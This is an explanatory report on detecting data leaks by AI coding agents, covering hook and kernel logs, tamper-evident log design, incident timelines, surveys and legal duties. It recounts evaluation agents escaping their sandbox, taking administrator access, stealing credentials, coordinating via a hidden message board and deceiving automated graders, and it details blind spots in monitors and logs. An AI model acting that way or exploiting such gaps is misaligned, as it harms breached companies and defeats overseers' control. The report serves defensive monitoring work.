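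Many of the rules search for specific strings. One denies shell commands that contain `| bash` or a few similar strings, because attackers often get an agent to download a script and run it in one step. The rule would also deny a harmless search of a project's documentation for that string. It would miss a script that the agent saved to a file and ran with a second command, although another rule might catch it. CNCF gives no figures for missed attacks or false alarms, so the monitoring period is also the deployer's only way to measure how well the rules fit.

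Prempti currently supports only Claude Code. Because Claude Code lets a call proceed when a hook fails, a deployer should stop the Falco process and check what happens to the next tool call.

### What the hook does not receive

Like any log of tool calls, a hook's log records the command but not what the command does when it runs. CNCF acknowledges this limit for Prempti. Three ways of reading `.env` show how quickly the log loses information about file access.

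| How the agent gets the contents | What a log like Elastic's shows |
|---|---|
| The agent's tool for reading files | The path of `.env` |
| The shell command `cat .env` | A command that contains the file's name |
| A test run that loads `.env` | `npm test` |

Elastic's published search for credential reads checks only the file path field. That field is empty in Elastic's sample entry for a shell command, so the search would find reads logged with a file path but miss those made through shell commands. A deployer can fix this by searching the command text too, though that still won't find reads where neither field names the file.

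Some sessions produce no events at all. Cursor's cloud agents sometimes begin with a few turns in a read-only environment, where hooks don't run. The agent probably does much of its reading during those turns. Cursor also ignores a user's personal hooks in the cloud. On a laptop, hooks that a company distributes through its Cursor account don't reach a developer who logs in with a personal account.

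Elastic's log also omits the reason for an action. Cursor offers events for the user's prompt and the model's thinking, so leaving them out was at least partly a choice in favour of privacy, although Elastic presents the gap as a limit of the events that the vendor provides. As a result, an investigator can see from the log that an agent opened a key but not whether it was following instructions from a web page. A possible compromise is to record the conversation's identifier, which Cursor includes with every event, and retrieve the full conversation only during an investigation.

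### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

Elastic's script makes its log file readable only by the user who owns it, which keeps out other people but not the agent. The agent or the developer can change the log lines until they reach the central database. A developer with administrator rights can also remove the hook. Elastic acknowledges both problems and describes its log as tamper-evident across the company, not tamper-proof.

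Company-managed settings make hooks harder to remove. In Claude Code, a user's option to turn off all hooks does not affect those the company manages, and the company can block all others. A repository's own settings can also turn off OpenTelemetry event export unless the company has locked that option, so a developer who opens a stranger's project might lose the log when it is most needed.

The best way to protect a log entry is to send it to another machine before the action happens. Claude Code can send a hook's data directly to a web address, without a local file. If the deployer also sets the hook to block on failure, the agent can act only after the log server has responded, so even a command meant to destroy evidence would be recorded before it ran. However, nobody can use the agent while the server is down. The delay is less of a concern, because Elastic's machines averaged about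 200 events a day, and a tenth of a second for each would add 20 seconds.

The server should store the entries in append-only form, so the laptop's credentials allow it to add entries but not to change or delete them. Someone who steals those credentials could add false entries but not remove real ones. Many storage services can also refuse all deletions for a fixed period, which protects the log from the company's own administrators. But if a password gets into such a log, nobody can remove it until the period ends, so the hook should remove secrets before sending anything.

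A laptop that works offline has to keep its entries for a while. A hash chain makes later changes detectable. A hash function H turns any text into a short value that is practically impossible to match with a different text. Each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

Suppose entry 1 records the read of `.env`, entry 2 a test run and entry 3 the `curl` command. If someone changes entry 1, h₁, h₂ and h₃ no longer match. If someone deletes entry 2, the chain breaks at entry 3.

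However, someone who can edit the file can also recalculate all the hashes, or delete the last entries and leave a shorter chain that is still valid. The laptop therefore has to send its latest hash to another machine regularly. If it does so every minute, nobody can secretly alter entries more than about a minute old. A chain also proves only that nobody changed the entries after the hook wrote them, not that the hook ran for every action.

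A deployer can set an alarm that goes off when a machine logs no events. An average machine at Elastic produces about 200 events a day, so one that is in use all morning without producing any is suspicious. Elastic suggests comparing the log with an independent inventory of machines that have the agent installed. The alarm has to account for whether the agent is in use, or it will go off every holiday. It also comes hours late and cannot detect one missing entry among 200.

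A company can find individual gaps in its hook logs by matching them against Claude Code's OpenTelemetry events. Claude Code gives each tool call an identifier that appears in both the hook's data and the events. If a `tool_result` event has no matching entry from a hook that should have recorded every call, the hook failed or someone deleted the entry. Claude Code also reports which hooks are active at the start of each session and how many of them later fail. The hook data and the events both come from Claude Code, so a modified copy of the program could falsify both. The provider's transcript is a more independent check for the sessions it covers.

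To find out which files a test script opened, the deployer still needs kernel records and must identify the agent's processes in them. Sysdig, which makes the recorder of that name, found that Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex each need their own rule because they run on different software. When tracing is on, Claude Code also gives every shell command an environment variable that identifies the current tool call, and programs started by the command normally inherit it. A kernel recorder that saved this variable could show which call led to `.env` being opened, even with several sub-agents working at once. A hostile program could change the variable, but an ordinary test script is unlikely to.

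## What incident reports show about the time of detection

Even complete hook and kernel records won't stop a leak unless a person or program reacts to them in time. Incident reports are the main evidence of how quickly people and programs react outside controlled tests.

The most detailed incident reports concern July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws, so it ran them without the cyber safeguards, system prompts and reviewing model that it uses in its products. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often a deployer's coding agent would behave this way, but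 it is much better evidence about detection because both companies published accounts of what their monitoring had recorded.

### Signals before the intrusion

OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the earliest confirmed activity to April 20, when an agent wrote a file to an internal server meant to supply software packages. The report lists no alert for that day.

OpenAI staff first noticed a problem around May 26, when an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents through the server and agents using the internet without permission. That day, agents also wrote a file to a website outside OpenAI's environment. OpenAI doesn't describe the file's contents or any response to what the team saw. It has found no evidence that the outside activity was connected to the later intrusion.

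On June 27, two weeks before the intrusion into Hugging Face, a cybersecurity monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual traffic inside the research network. Responders traced the traffic to a security evaluation whose agents were using the package server to communicate and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

Late on July 4, the agents' heavy use of the package server made it unavailable. OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert on July 5, and this time responders found an unauthorised administrator account. They took the server offline the same day and revoked the agents' credentials. By then the agents had held administrator rights for about nine days. An outage is an unreliable warning, since agents that used the server less would not have caused one.

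OpenAI rebuilt the server, blocked the route the agents had used, and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7. Early on July 8, agents reached the internet again. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not yet know about the agents' message board or understand its significance, although the internal team had seen it in May and the responders had found it on June 27.

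Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes these events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. For June 27, "failed to act" is fairer, though the decision looks worse in hindsight than it may have looked that day. Security evaluations are supposed to produce suspicious traffic, and OpenAI doesn't report how many similar alerts its tool had raised or how many came from harmless tests. Without those numbers, nobody outside the company can tell how often OpenAI would have had to interrupt legitimate work to catch this case.

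### From the first stolen data to the link

According to OpenAI's timeline, agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC on July 11, and 26 minutes later they had shared Hugging Face credentials with other agents. They downloaded private source code early on July 13. OpenAI lists no alert of its own between July 5 and July 19.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and that the company learned of its agents' role a week after the event.

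The alert that led to the discovery came at 12:03 UTC on July 19 and concerned a different set of actions. By then, agents were working their way into OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the monitoring tool had detected unusual requests to the service that manages accounts and access rights. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert.

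OpenAI doesn't explain the interval. Part of the reason may be that the alert came shortly after five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where the company is based. The alerts of June 27 and July 5 also fell on weekends. Agents keep working when staff are at home, so a deployer who lets them run unattended needs either someone on call or a program that can stop them.

On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. Hugging Face also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation. OpenAI had not found the connection from its logs alone in the nine days since the first data left, but the two companies identified it within a day of comparing records.

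Stopping every version of the model took longer. By July 23, staff had reported that all work involving the research model's family had been shut down. But on July 29, OpenAI found and stopped another version that had been running with little traffic.

Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls the incident a failure of security operations rather than a demonstration of what AI can do. That is only part of the explanation, since the agents did find previously unknown flaws. On detection, though, the timeline mostly supports him, because a better detector would not have changed the decision of June 27.

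### What Hugging Face recorded

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery of the intrusion to a system that uses a language model to separate real signals from daily noise in security records. The system flagged the intrusion by correlating several signals.

The disclosure gives no time for this first alert. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), which summarizes Hugging Face's later and longer account, puts the agents' last action at 14:14 UTC on Monday, July 13, after the security team had cut network access. The team therefore cut access no more than about 58 hours after the first internal data left.

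According to noze, several of Hugging Face's monitoring systems produced signals during the attack, but nobody combined them or raised their priority in time. This fits the company's own description if the model-assisted system connected the signals only near the end. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes, "any day of the week". The wording suggests that nobody looked at the weekend's alerts right away, though the company doesn't say so directly.

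Hugging Face used language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion. The models rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoy activity in hours, where the company would normally expect days. *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, Hugging Face's interactive replay of the events, gives a final count of 17,613 actions. Of these, 7,677 took place on July 11, an average of more than five a minute.

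In a passage quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company says it reconstructed the 17,613 actions from the agent's logs on a code sandbox. The count begins on July 9, but the agents were inside Hugging Face's infrastructure for only about two and a half days. The investigators therefore had a much fuller record than the company's monitors had during the attack, so the actions should not be treated as 17,613 missed chances to raise an alarm. Even in this fuller record, a simple search found only a quarter as many secrets as a search that first decoded them, and a plain-text scanner running during the attack would presumably have had the same difficulty.

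Hugging Face first tried models hosted by commercial providers for this analysis, but the providers' safety filters blocked requests containing real attack commands because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to noze, the models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials from going to another company.

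The refusals affected the investigation, but nothing in the disclosure suggests that they delayed the first alert. Similar refusals could delay an alert for a deployer who uses a hosted model to review agents' actions, as several monitors in earlier sections do. Such a deployer should test the reviewer on records of a real attack and decide beforehand what happens if it refuses. Treating a refusal as "no problem found" would be the worst choice, because the reviewer is most likely to refuse when the record looks like an attack.

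Readers also need both companies' accounts to see what data left. Hugging Face first reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. noze lists five datasets with solutions to security tests, and adds that network records ruled out bulk copying from one internal database. OpenAI reports that agents also downloaded four private code repositories. Dubach cautions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no bulk extraction in the reviewed logs doesn't mean that no data left. A deployer who reads "no evidence of exfiltration" in an incident notice should ask which logs the investigators had.

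### Would OpenAI's production safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI claims that its production safeguards would have detected the activity as unsafe. The evidence for this differs between safeguards.

OpenAI's classifiers, which block dangerous cybersecurity requests, would have flagged the agents' work. But the evaluation consisted of exploiting security flaws, so the classifiers would presumably also have flagged an agent that did as OpenAI asked and stayed inside its sandbox, and using them would have stopped the evaluation itself. The incident is therefore no evidence that the classifiers can recognise unsanctioned access during ordinary programming, where reading `.env` and making a web request don't look like a cyberattack.

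In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, production system prompts and the software around the model reduced the models' tendency to compromise systems outside the task to less than 1% of its original level. These measures are preventive, so they wouldn't have produced an earlier alert, and the reduction may not be enough when many agents are involved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. One percent of that would be seven agents, and it is hard to say whether seven could have carried out the attack, because the agents depended heavily on one another's discoveries.

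The claim is strongest for auto-review, the optional reviewer in Codex. OpenAI ran it on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. It flags actions before they happen, so this counts as early detection. Because the agents took many dangerous actions, the reviewer could have exposed a run without catching all of them.

However, OpenAI doesn't report how many runs it tested or how often the reviewer flags harmless ones. A reviewer that flagged every run would get a perfect score on such a test. Auto-review also checks only calls that need elevated permissions, and it may respond by asking the user. In an evaluation with tens of thousands of agents, no user watches each session, so auto-review would have had to block the calls itself. It also helps only customers who have turned it on.

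OpenAI separately claims that the current version of its research monitoring, which covers the models' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because the models wrote very openly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the automated graders. But OpenAI expanded this monitoring after the incident, when it had already studied the agents' behaviour closely, so a test on a new incident would be more convincing.

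The monitor also needs accurate records. METR found that about 7% of the agent transcripts it evaluated contained some small-scale false output. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors receive. METR did not check this claim because OpenAI's report was outside the scope of its investigation.

A correct alert a day earlier would have helped only if someone had stopped the agents, and on June 27 staff had two weeks to do so. In this respect, OpenAI's new response rules matter more than its new monitor. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitor flagging worrying activity. If an alert pages staff, they are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The default after a severe alert is now to stop the run, whereas on June 27 it was to continue. OpenAI is also working on a way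 to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers.

### Two cases on developers' machines

In *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, Heaton (2026) reports that the security company Glow found more than 13,000 internal screenshots in public GitHub repositories. Coding agents had published them, with no attacker involved and outside any security test. The screenshots came from developers at over 300 organisations and showed customers' billing records, an internal payments console and unreleased features.

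Developers had asked their agents for before-and-after images of a change. GitHub's command-line tool could not attach images to a proposed code change at the time, so the agents uploaded them to a public repository and added a link. The developers saw the images, assumed the task was finished, and did not notice the leak. At one software company, someone saved the method as a reusable instruction, and within a week more than a dozen agents were applying it to every ticket.

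This went on for a few months, and Heaton reports no alarm at any of the affected organisations. The usual checks were unlikely to raise one. Glow found 93% of the cases under employees' personal accounts, which a scan of the company's own repositories doesn't cover. Secret scanners search text, so they would not detect a password visible in a picture. A list of permitted destinations would not have helped either, because coding agents normally need access to GitHub.

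A hook could have given an early signal, because the command that creates a public repository is a tool call that comes before the upload. Heaton recommends requiring a person's approval for that command, which shouldn't cause many interruptions because programming tasks rarely call for a new public repository. In September, GitHub added an option for attaching images directly, which removes the agents' reason for creating one.

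Glow sells software for controlling agents and has not published its counting method. The Hacker News independently identified about 130 public repositories created by one of the tools involved, which confirms how the images became public but not Glow's total.

Smith (2026) describes another leak of this type in *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub*. In November, outside researchers at the security company Apiiro found 2,539 secrets, including database passwords and SSH credentials, in 1,994 repositories. Apiiro traced them to Claude Code's option to approve a command and not be asked again. These secrets, too, were already public when Apiiro found them.

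In Adversa's test of GitHub Copilot CLI, the production passwords were leaked within 28 seconds. The only record of the leak that Heaton describes was at the receiving end, and a real attacker would not have reported it. Because this was a test, there was no human response to time. Notifying staff within 30 minutes, OpenAI's new goal, would be too late, since that is about 64 times as long as the leak took. Paging "in minutes", as Hugging Face now does, would also be too late.

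Adversa also warns that users who leave model selection on automatic don't see which model handles the session. Some models refused the attack, so a deployer investigating such a leak would want the log to record the model's name, as Elastic's records do, to find other sessions at similar risk.

### Leaks that never reach a report

In every completed leak described above, data had left before anyone stopped it. This doesn't mean that monitoring usually fails, because published cases come almost entirely from leaks that succeeded and that somebody later found and chose to disclose. Nobody writes an incident report when a proxy refuses an upload and the developer closes the warning, or when an upload succeeds and nobody notices.

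Incident reports cannot show how often monitoring stops leaks if companies report only the leaks they discover afterwards. Suppose agents attempt 100 leaks at each of two companies. At the first, monitoring stops 70, staff discover 10 afterwards, and 20 go unnoticed. At the second, monitoring stops none, staff discover 10 afterwards, and 90 go unnoticed. Each company would publish 10 reports, all about data that had already left, and a reader could not tell from them which company had stopped more leaks.

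Published detection times are also probably too short on average, because a leak from this summer that nobody finds until 2028 can't appear in a 2026 report. Researchers can search public GitHub repositories for screenshots and passwords, but not a stranger's private server. Cases where an agent accidentally published data, rather than sending it somewhere private, may therefore be overrepresented among the known leaks.

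Whether and how companies disclose incidents depends on publicity and on their own interests. Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta reported real-world intrusions by their own models during testing in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Some of those cases might have stayed private if Hugging Face had not disclosed the attack first. OpenAI published its report the same week Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company, so it had reason to word the report carefully. METR's investigation did not cover how OpenAI detected or investigated the incident. The times of OpenAI's alerts therefore come from the company's own account, although Hugging Face's records support the link made on July 20.

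Companies could fill part of this gap, because blocked attempts leave records, such as the warnings that GitHub's firewall adds to pull requests. If a company published how many attempts it had blocked, along with the leaks it found later, others could better judge its monitoring. The published data would still omit unnoticed leaks, and only tests with planted data can give an idea of how many there are.

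The table lists the cases, with times in UTC where a clock time is known. In the first three rows, "internal data" means data from Hugging Face's own systems.

| Case | First recorded signal | First human response | Had data already left? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May | Around May 26: staff saw forbidden internet access | None described | At least one file had left OpenAI; no Hugging Face internal data |
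| OpenAI, June | June 27: alert on network traffic | Responders found the source and let the run continue | No Hugging Face internal data |
| OpenAI, early July | July 5: alert after an outage late on July 4 | Same day: server taken offline | No Hugging Face internal data |
| OpenAI, July 19 | 12:03: alert on identity-related calls | 17:37: responders began stopping runs; link to Hugging Face on July 20 | Yes, from Hugging Face since July 11 |
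| Hugging Face | During the intrusion; exact time not disclosed | Network access cut by 14:14 on July 13 | Yes, since 04:38 on July 11 |
| Published screenshots | Glow's search, after a few months | None reported at the affected organisations | Yes, to public repositories |
| Adversa's test | File reached the testers' server within 28 seconds | None to measure | Yes |

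## How widely agents are monitored, and what the law requires

On June 27, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert, on-call staff read it, and the run continued. Surveys of other organisations mostly cover the earlier question of whether they have such a tool or believe they could respond. The published results also concern AI agents or AI systems in general, so they don't show how many deployers would have a record of a coding agent opening `.env`.

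### What the surveys asked

ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, ran the largest poll and summarised the answers in *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026). EY, an accounting and consulting firm, worked with Oxford Economics to survey business and government leaders, and EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* reports the results.

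Security vendors paid for the other three surveys in the table. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit, carried out one for Token Security. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reports another, for the identity-software company Strata. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the third, which the research firm EMA carried out for Cequence Security. According to TechInformed, all of EMA's respondents worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents.

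| Survey and sponsor | Respondents | Question, as reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISACA, own poll | Over 3,400 audit, security and privacy professionals | How long would it take to halt an AI system after a security incident? | 56% don't know |
| EY, own survey | 1,754 senior leaders | Could you halt an agent or revoke its access immediately? | 65% yes |
| EMA, for Cequence | 202 technology and security leaders | Can you detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, automatically? | 32.2% yes |
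| EMA, for Cequence | The same | Could you easily produce a complete audit trail of one agent's last 30 days? | Just over 46% no |
| Alliance, for Strata | Number not given | Do you keep a real-time inventory of agents? | 21% yes |
| Alliance, for Strata | The same | Can you reliably trace agents' actions to a person or system in every environment? | 28% yes |
| Alliance, for Token | 418 IT and security professionals | Have you discovered a previously unknown agent in the past year? | 82% yes |

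EY's figure for stopping an agent is twice EMA's, probably because EMA's question covered noticing the problem as well as stopping the agent, while EY's covered only stopping it once somebody had noticed. Radar Digital's *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents, survey says* reports an even lower figure, from a survey by the vendor Salt Security that asked about automatic interruption. Only automatic interruption could be fast enough to stop a leak like the one in Adversa's test.

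Few organisations seem to have checked whether they could stop an agent. In ISACA's *The AI Security Gap*, only 12% of respondents said their organisation has a documented shutdown process that it tests regularly. OpenAI's experience in July shows why testing matters. Staff found another version of the research model running six days after they had reported the shutdown complete. ISACA's 56% is weaker evidence, because an auditor may not know about a procedure that the security team has.

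The Cloud Security Alliance announced in a press release that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents, but the survey question was about agents that respondents had discovered. A company that searches thoroughly will discover more of them. The 82% figure is still hard to reconcile with the 68% of respondents in the same survey who were highly confident that they could see their agents.

Incident rates vary even more with the wording. EMA's figure of 65% combines the 29% of organisations that reported measurable harm with the 36% that caught the problem before it caused any. In EY's survey, 99% reported a problem or near miss that required intervention, but EY didn't ask how serious it was. Only seven of EMA's 202 organisations most often learned of such behaviour from a customer or partner, but organisations could only report behaviour they had found out about.

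Every sponsor in the table except ISACA sells products or advice for controlling agents, and ISACA sells training and certificates. Token also helped write the questionnaire for its survey. The answers may still be honest, and a vendor's survey can show that a problem is common among its respondents, but not how common it is across all companies. With 202 respondents, EMA's 32.2% has a margin of error of about six percentage points even if the sample was random, and samples for online business surveys rarely are. Differences between surveys can't show a trend when each one uses its own questions.

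### Available, switched on and read

Organizations that log agent activity can't always use the logs to trace what an agent did. In Strata's survey, 43% of respondents had audit logs that included context and 45% could trace whole sessions, but only 28% could trace actions everywhere their agents ran. This is probably partly because agents run in several places, each with its own log.

A company may also lack records because nobody turned on the product feature that creates them. To get Claude Code transcripts through Anthropic's Compliance API, the company's primary owner (the top administrator of its Claude account) must first enable the API. Anthropic doesn't record local sessions while the API is off, so a company that enables it after an incident won't find earlier local sessions there.

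Anthropic's *Visibility*, a lesson for administrators, recommends sending the records to a security team that already reviews other logs and naming the person who will read them. It warns that "a record no one reviews isn't actually a control". The lesson says a company with no review process may leave the Compliance API off if it writes down what would make it turn the API on. This makes sense for early detection, because an unread log can't stop anything, but the log is still valuable after a leak, when the deployer has to find out which files the agent read. A company that leaves the API off should at least keep its own hook logs.

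OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company handles the middle step for its own staff. Employees must log in to Codex through the company's ChatGPT workspace, so their activity reaches its compliance logs. The company also turns on Codex's network proxy and blocks `pastebin.com`, a site where anyone can post text. Elastic went further in one respect by confirming that events from its laptops were arriving.

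### What Anthropic and OpenAI keep

The records that a customer can get from the model provider depend on the subscription and on how the developer logs in.

| Agent and login | What the customer can retrieve | Kept for |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Enterprise account | Prompts, responses, tool calls and their results | Six years, or the company's own shorter or longer limit |
| The same, with HIPAA readiness | The same | 30 days |
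| The same, with zero data retention | No transcript | Not applicable |
| Claude Code, Console API key | Administrative events, without prompts or responses | Six years |
| Codex, ChatGPT enterprise workspace | Prompts, responses, user, time and model | 30 days |
| Codex, API key | Nothing through the compliance export | Depends on the company's settings |

HIPAA is the American law on health data. Zero data retention is an arrangement under which Anthropic normally doesn't store prompts or responses after replying. The retention periods for Claude Code come from Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration*. For Codex, OpenAI's *Governance* lists the exported fields, and a separate OpenAI help page gives the 30-day limit. Vaughan (2026) notes in *Codex CLI Governance APIs* that API keys are excluded.

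Smaller customers get less access to audit records. Anthropic's *Access the Compliance API* says that the API is available only to Enterprise plans and customers of its developer platform, and that developer platform customers can't use it to retrieve conversations. codenote's *How to Get Audit Logs on Claude Team Plan*, a developer's comparison, lists neither audit logs nor the Compliance API for the cheaper Team plan. A company on that plan can still collect records through hooks.

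Both providers leave out sessions that use an API key, a common way to run agents in automated builds. Unattended agents may therefore leave the weakest record with the provider. A developer can also keep sessions out of the record by switching to a personal key, which is a good reason to force the login as OpenAI does.

Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ* now lists the transcripts of Claude Code sessions as stable, no longer in beta. They have several gaps besides the excluded sessions:

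- By default, the interface cuts each tool input and each piece of text in a result to 10,000 bytes. If an agent reads a 50,000-byte settings file with a key on the last line, the investigator won't see the key without requesting a longer version, up to about a megabyte.
- A placeholder replaces each image or PDF. In a case like the published screenshots, the transcript could show the upload command but not the customer's billing record in the picture.
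- The transcript omits the system prompt, the tool definitions and the configuration of MCP servers, so an investigator may not be able to tell what a tool could reach.

OpenAI's list of exported fields includes prompts and responses, but not commands, file paths or tool results. A Codex customer would need to check a sample export to know whether it shows which files an agent read.

Leaks can go unnoticed for much longer than the 30-day limit. Agents published the screenshots in Heaton's report for a few months before Glow found them, and by then a 30-day log would have lost the earliest sessions. OpenAI tells customers who need longer retention to download the logs continuously. New records become available within minutes, according to OpenAI's *New tools for ChatGPT Enterprise*, so customers can also search them for leaks, but too late to stop most of them.

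Anthropic offers one earlier control, called "inference hooks", in which a server run by the deploying company or its vendor checks every prompt and allows or denies it before Claude answers. A deployer who wants to keep `.env` from the model should test whether the check also covers the text of files that the agent adds to later requests.

### The EU AI Act's logging duties

The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules on logs, but only for high-risk systems. Article 12 requires providers to design these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. For most high-risk systems, the article doesn't list which events to record, so it wouldn't necessarily require a log of every opened file.

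Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26 places the same duty on deployers. Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change that period. Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system's operation and to assign human oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. A deployer of a high-risk system therefore can't comply just by storing logs that nobody reads. A deployer relying on an export that lasts 30 days would also have to save its own copies.

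These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. According to Forkast, the December 2027 date also applies to high-risk AI in the workplace.

An ordinary coding agent will often fall outside the rules even then, because the classification depends mainly on a system's intended purpose. Annex III includes uses such as ranking job applicants and assessing people's credit, but not writing or repairing software. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a test in a program that ranks applicants. The program is probably high-risk, and its provider must meet the Act's requirements. Repairing the program doesn't normally make the agent high-risk, because the agent doesn't rank anybody. That would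 change if the company had the agent assess the applicants.

The monitor could be more likely than the agent to count as high-risk, because Annex III also covers AI systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. A language model that checks an agent's commands for leaks has a different purpose. But if managers used the same model to compare how carefully developers supervise their agents, it might count as high-risk. The company would then have to tell the affected workers and their representatives before using it.

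Other rules can require logs regardless of how the AI Act classifies an agent. PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's security standard, requires companies to keep audit logs for systems that handle card data. They must keep the logs for at least 12 months, with the latest three months ready for analysis. The requirement still applies when an agent working on such a system is only writing code.

### Limits on recording developers

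A coding agent's log usually also records a person's work, including when the developer started, what they asked for and how often they had to try again. An entry that can be linked to a developer is personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Anthropic's transcripts include the user's email address. Telemetry from Cowork, its agent for office work, also includes the email address, along with the paths of connected folders, which Anthropic suggests filtering out if a company's rules require it.

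The GDPR doesn't forbid such logs. An employer can often rely on its legitimate interest in security, if that interest outweighs the effect on employees. Consent is rarely a safe basis, because employees may not feel free to refuse. The employer must explain the monitoring, collect only the data it needs and delete the data once that need ends. Large-scale or systematic monitoring of staff often requires a written impact assessment first.

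These principles favour a log like Elastic's, which leaves out prompts and file contents, over a full transcript of every session. The GDPR sets no fixed retention period for security logs, but a company that accepts Anthropic's six-year default should be able to explain why it needs to keep them that long. Deleting logs too early is also a problem, because a company must notify the regulator of most personal data breaches within 72 hours of becoming aware of them, and without logs it may not know whose data the agent sent.

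National or state employment law can add conditions. In Germany, a works council, the elected body that represents employees, has a right of co-determination over technical systems that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, so an employer needs its agreement before recording agents in a way that also records developers. New York State requires private employers to give new employees written notice of electronic monitoring.

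In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of an engineer whose employer had read his private messages. It found that Romania's courts had not properly protected his privacy. They should have examined whether he knew about the monitoring beforehand, how intrusive it was and whether a milder method would have worked. For a coding agent, a milder method might be to retrieve full conversations only during an investigation, as suggested for Elastic's log.

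Giving the agent its own account would also help, because the company could then monitor that account more closely than the developer's. ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents* reports that more than two thirds of organisations in a survey for the vendor Aembit couldn't clearly tell human activity from an agent's.

### Guidance from security agencies

NIST, the American standards agency, publishes a catalogue of security controls called SP 800-53, which federal agencies must use and many companies follow voluntarily. It already covers choosing which events to log, reviewing the records, protecting them from changes and deciding how long to keep them. Versions for single agents and groups of agents are still only planned. The page for that project, now titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, has an outline only for predictive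 AI, such as systems that forecast or classify.

In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Work that lets a coding agent read production passwords is unlikely to qualify.

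Two of the guidance's scenarios concern logs. In the first, an attacker takes over a tool used by a purchasing agent and approves payments through it. The log shows a trusted agent doing its usual work, which delays detection. In the second, an employee asks an agent that installs updates to also "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes them because its permissions allow it. Sending the logs to a system the agent can't write to would prevent the second problem but not the first.

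In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended continuously monitoring agents' behaviour, decisions and tool use, and keeping comprehensive logs. None of this guidance binds most private companies, though a regulator or court could refer to it when judging whether a company had taken reasonable care.

### What monitoring costs an organisation

Storing a log of tool calls is cheap, while storing a full kernel log costs more. The estimates below use Elastic's figures of 1,100 machines and 217,000 events a day. They assume that each event takes up one kilobyte, each machine produces 1 GB of kernel records a day, and storage costs two cents per gigabyte per month. The estimate for staff time assumes $75 an hour and uses the earlier example in which a rule wrongly flags 0.1% of events.

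| Item | Amount | Approximate yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Storing a year of tool-call events | 79 GB | $20 |
| Storing a year of full kernel records | 400,000 GB | $96,000 |
| Dismissing false alarms | 13,000 hours | $1 million |

A searchable log database costs much more than plain storage, so the first two figures are underestimates. Staff time is still likely to be the largest expense unless the company sends most questions to developers or has a program handle them.

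Developers' resistance is harder to measure because these surveys asked managers and security professionals, not developers. Elastic's engineers didn't object to the company's logging, but the logging script blocks nothing and doesn't record their code or conversations.

So few companies block actions automatically probably also because blocking interrupts work. In Token's survey, 38% of respondents said an action outside an agent's scope needs a person's approval, 24% said it must be logged, and only 11% block it. EconoTimes also mentions an IBM survey in which 75% of respondents said governance, risk or compliance had delayed AI-driven action. That figure covers every kind of review, so monitoring may account for only a small part of it.

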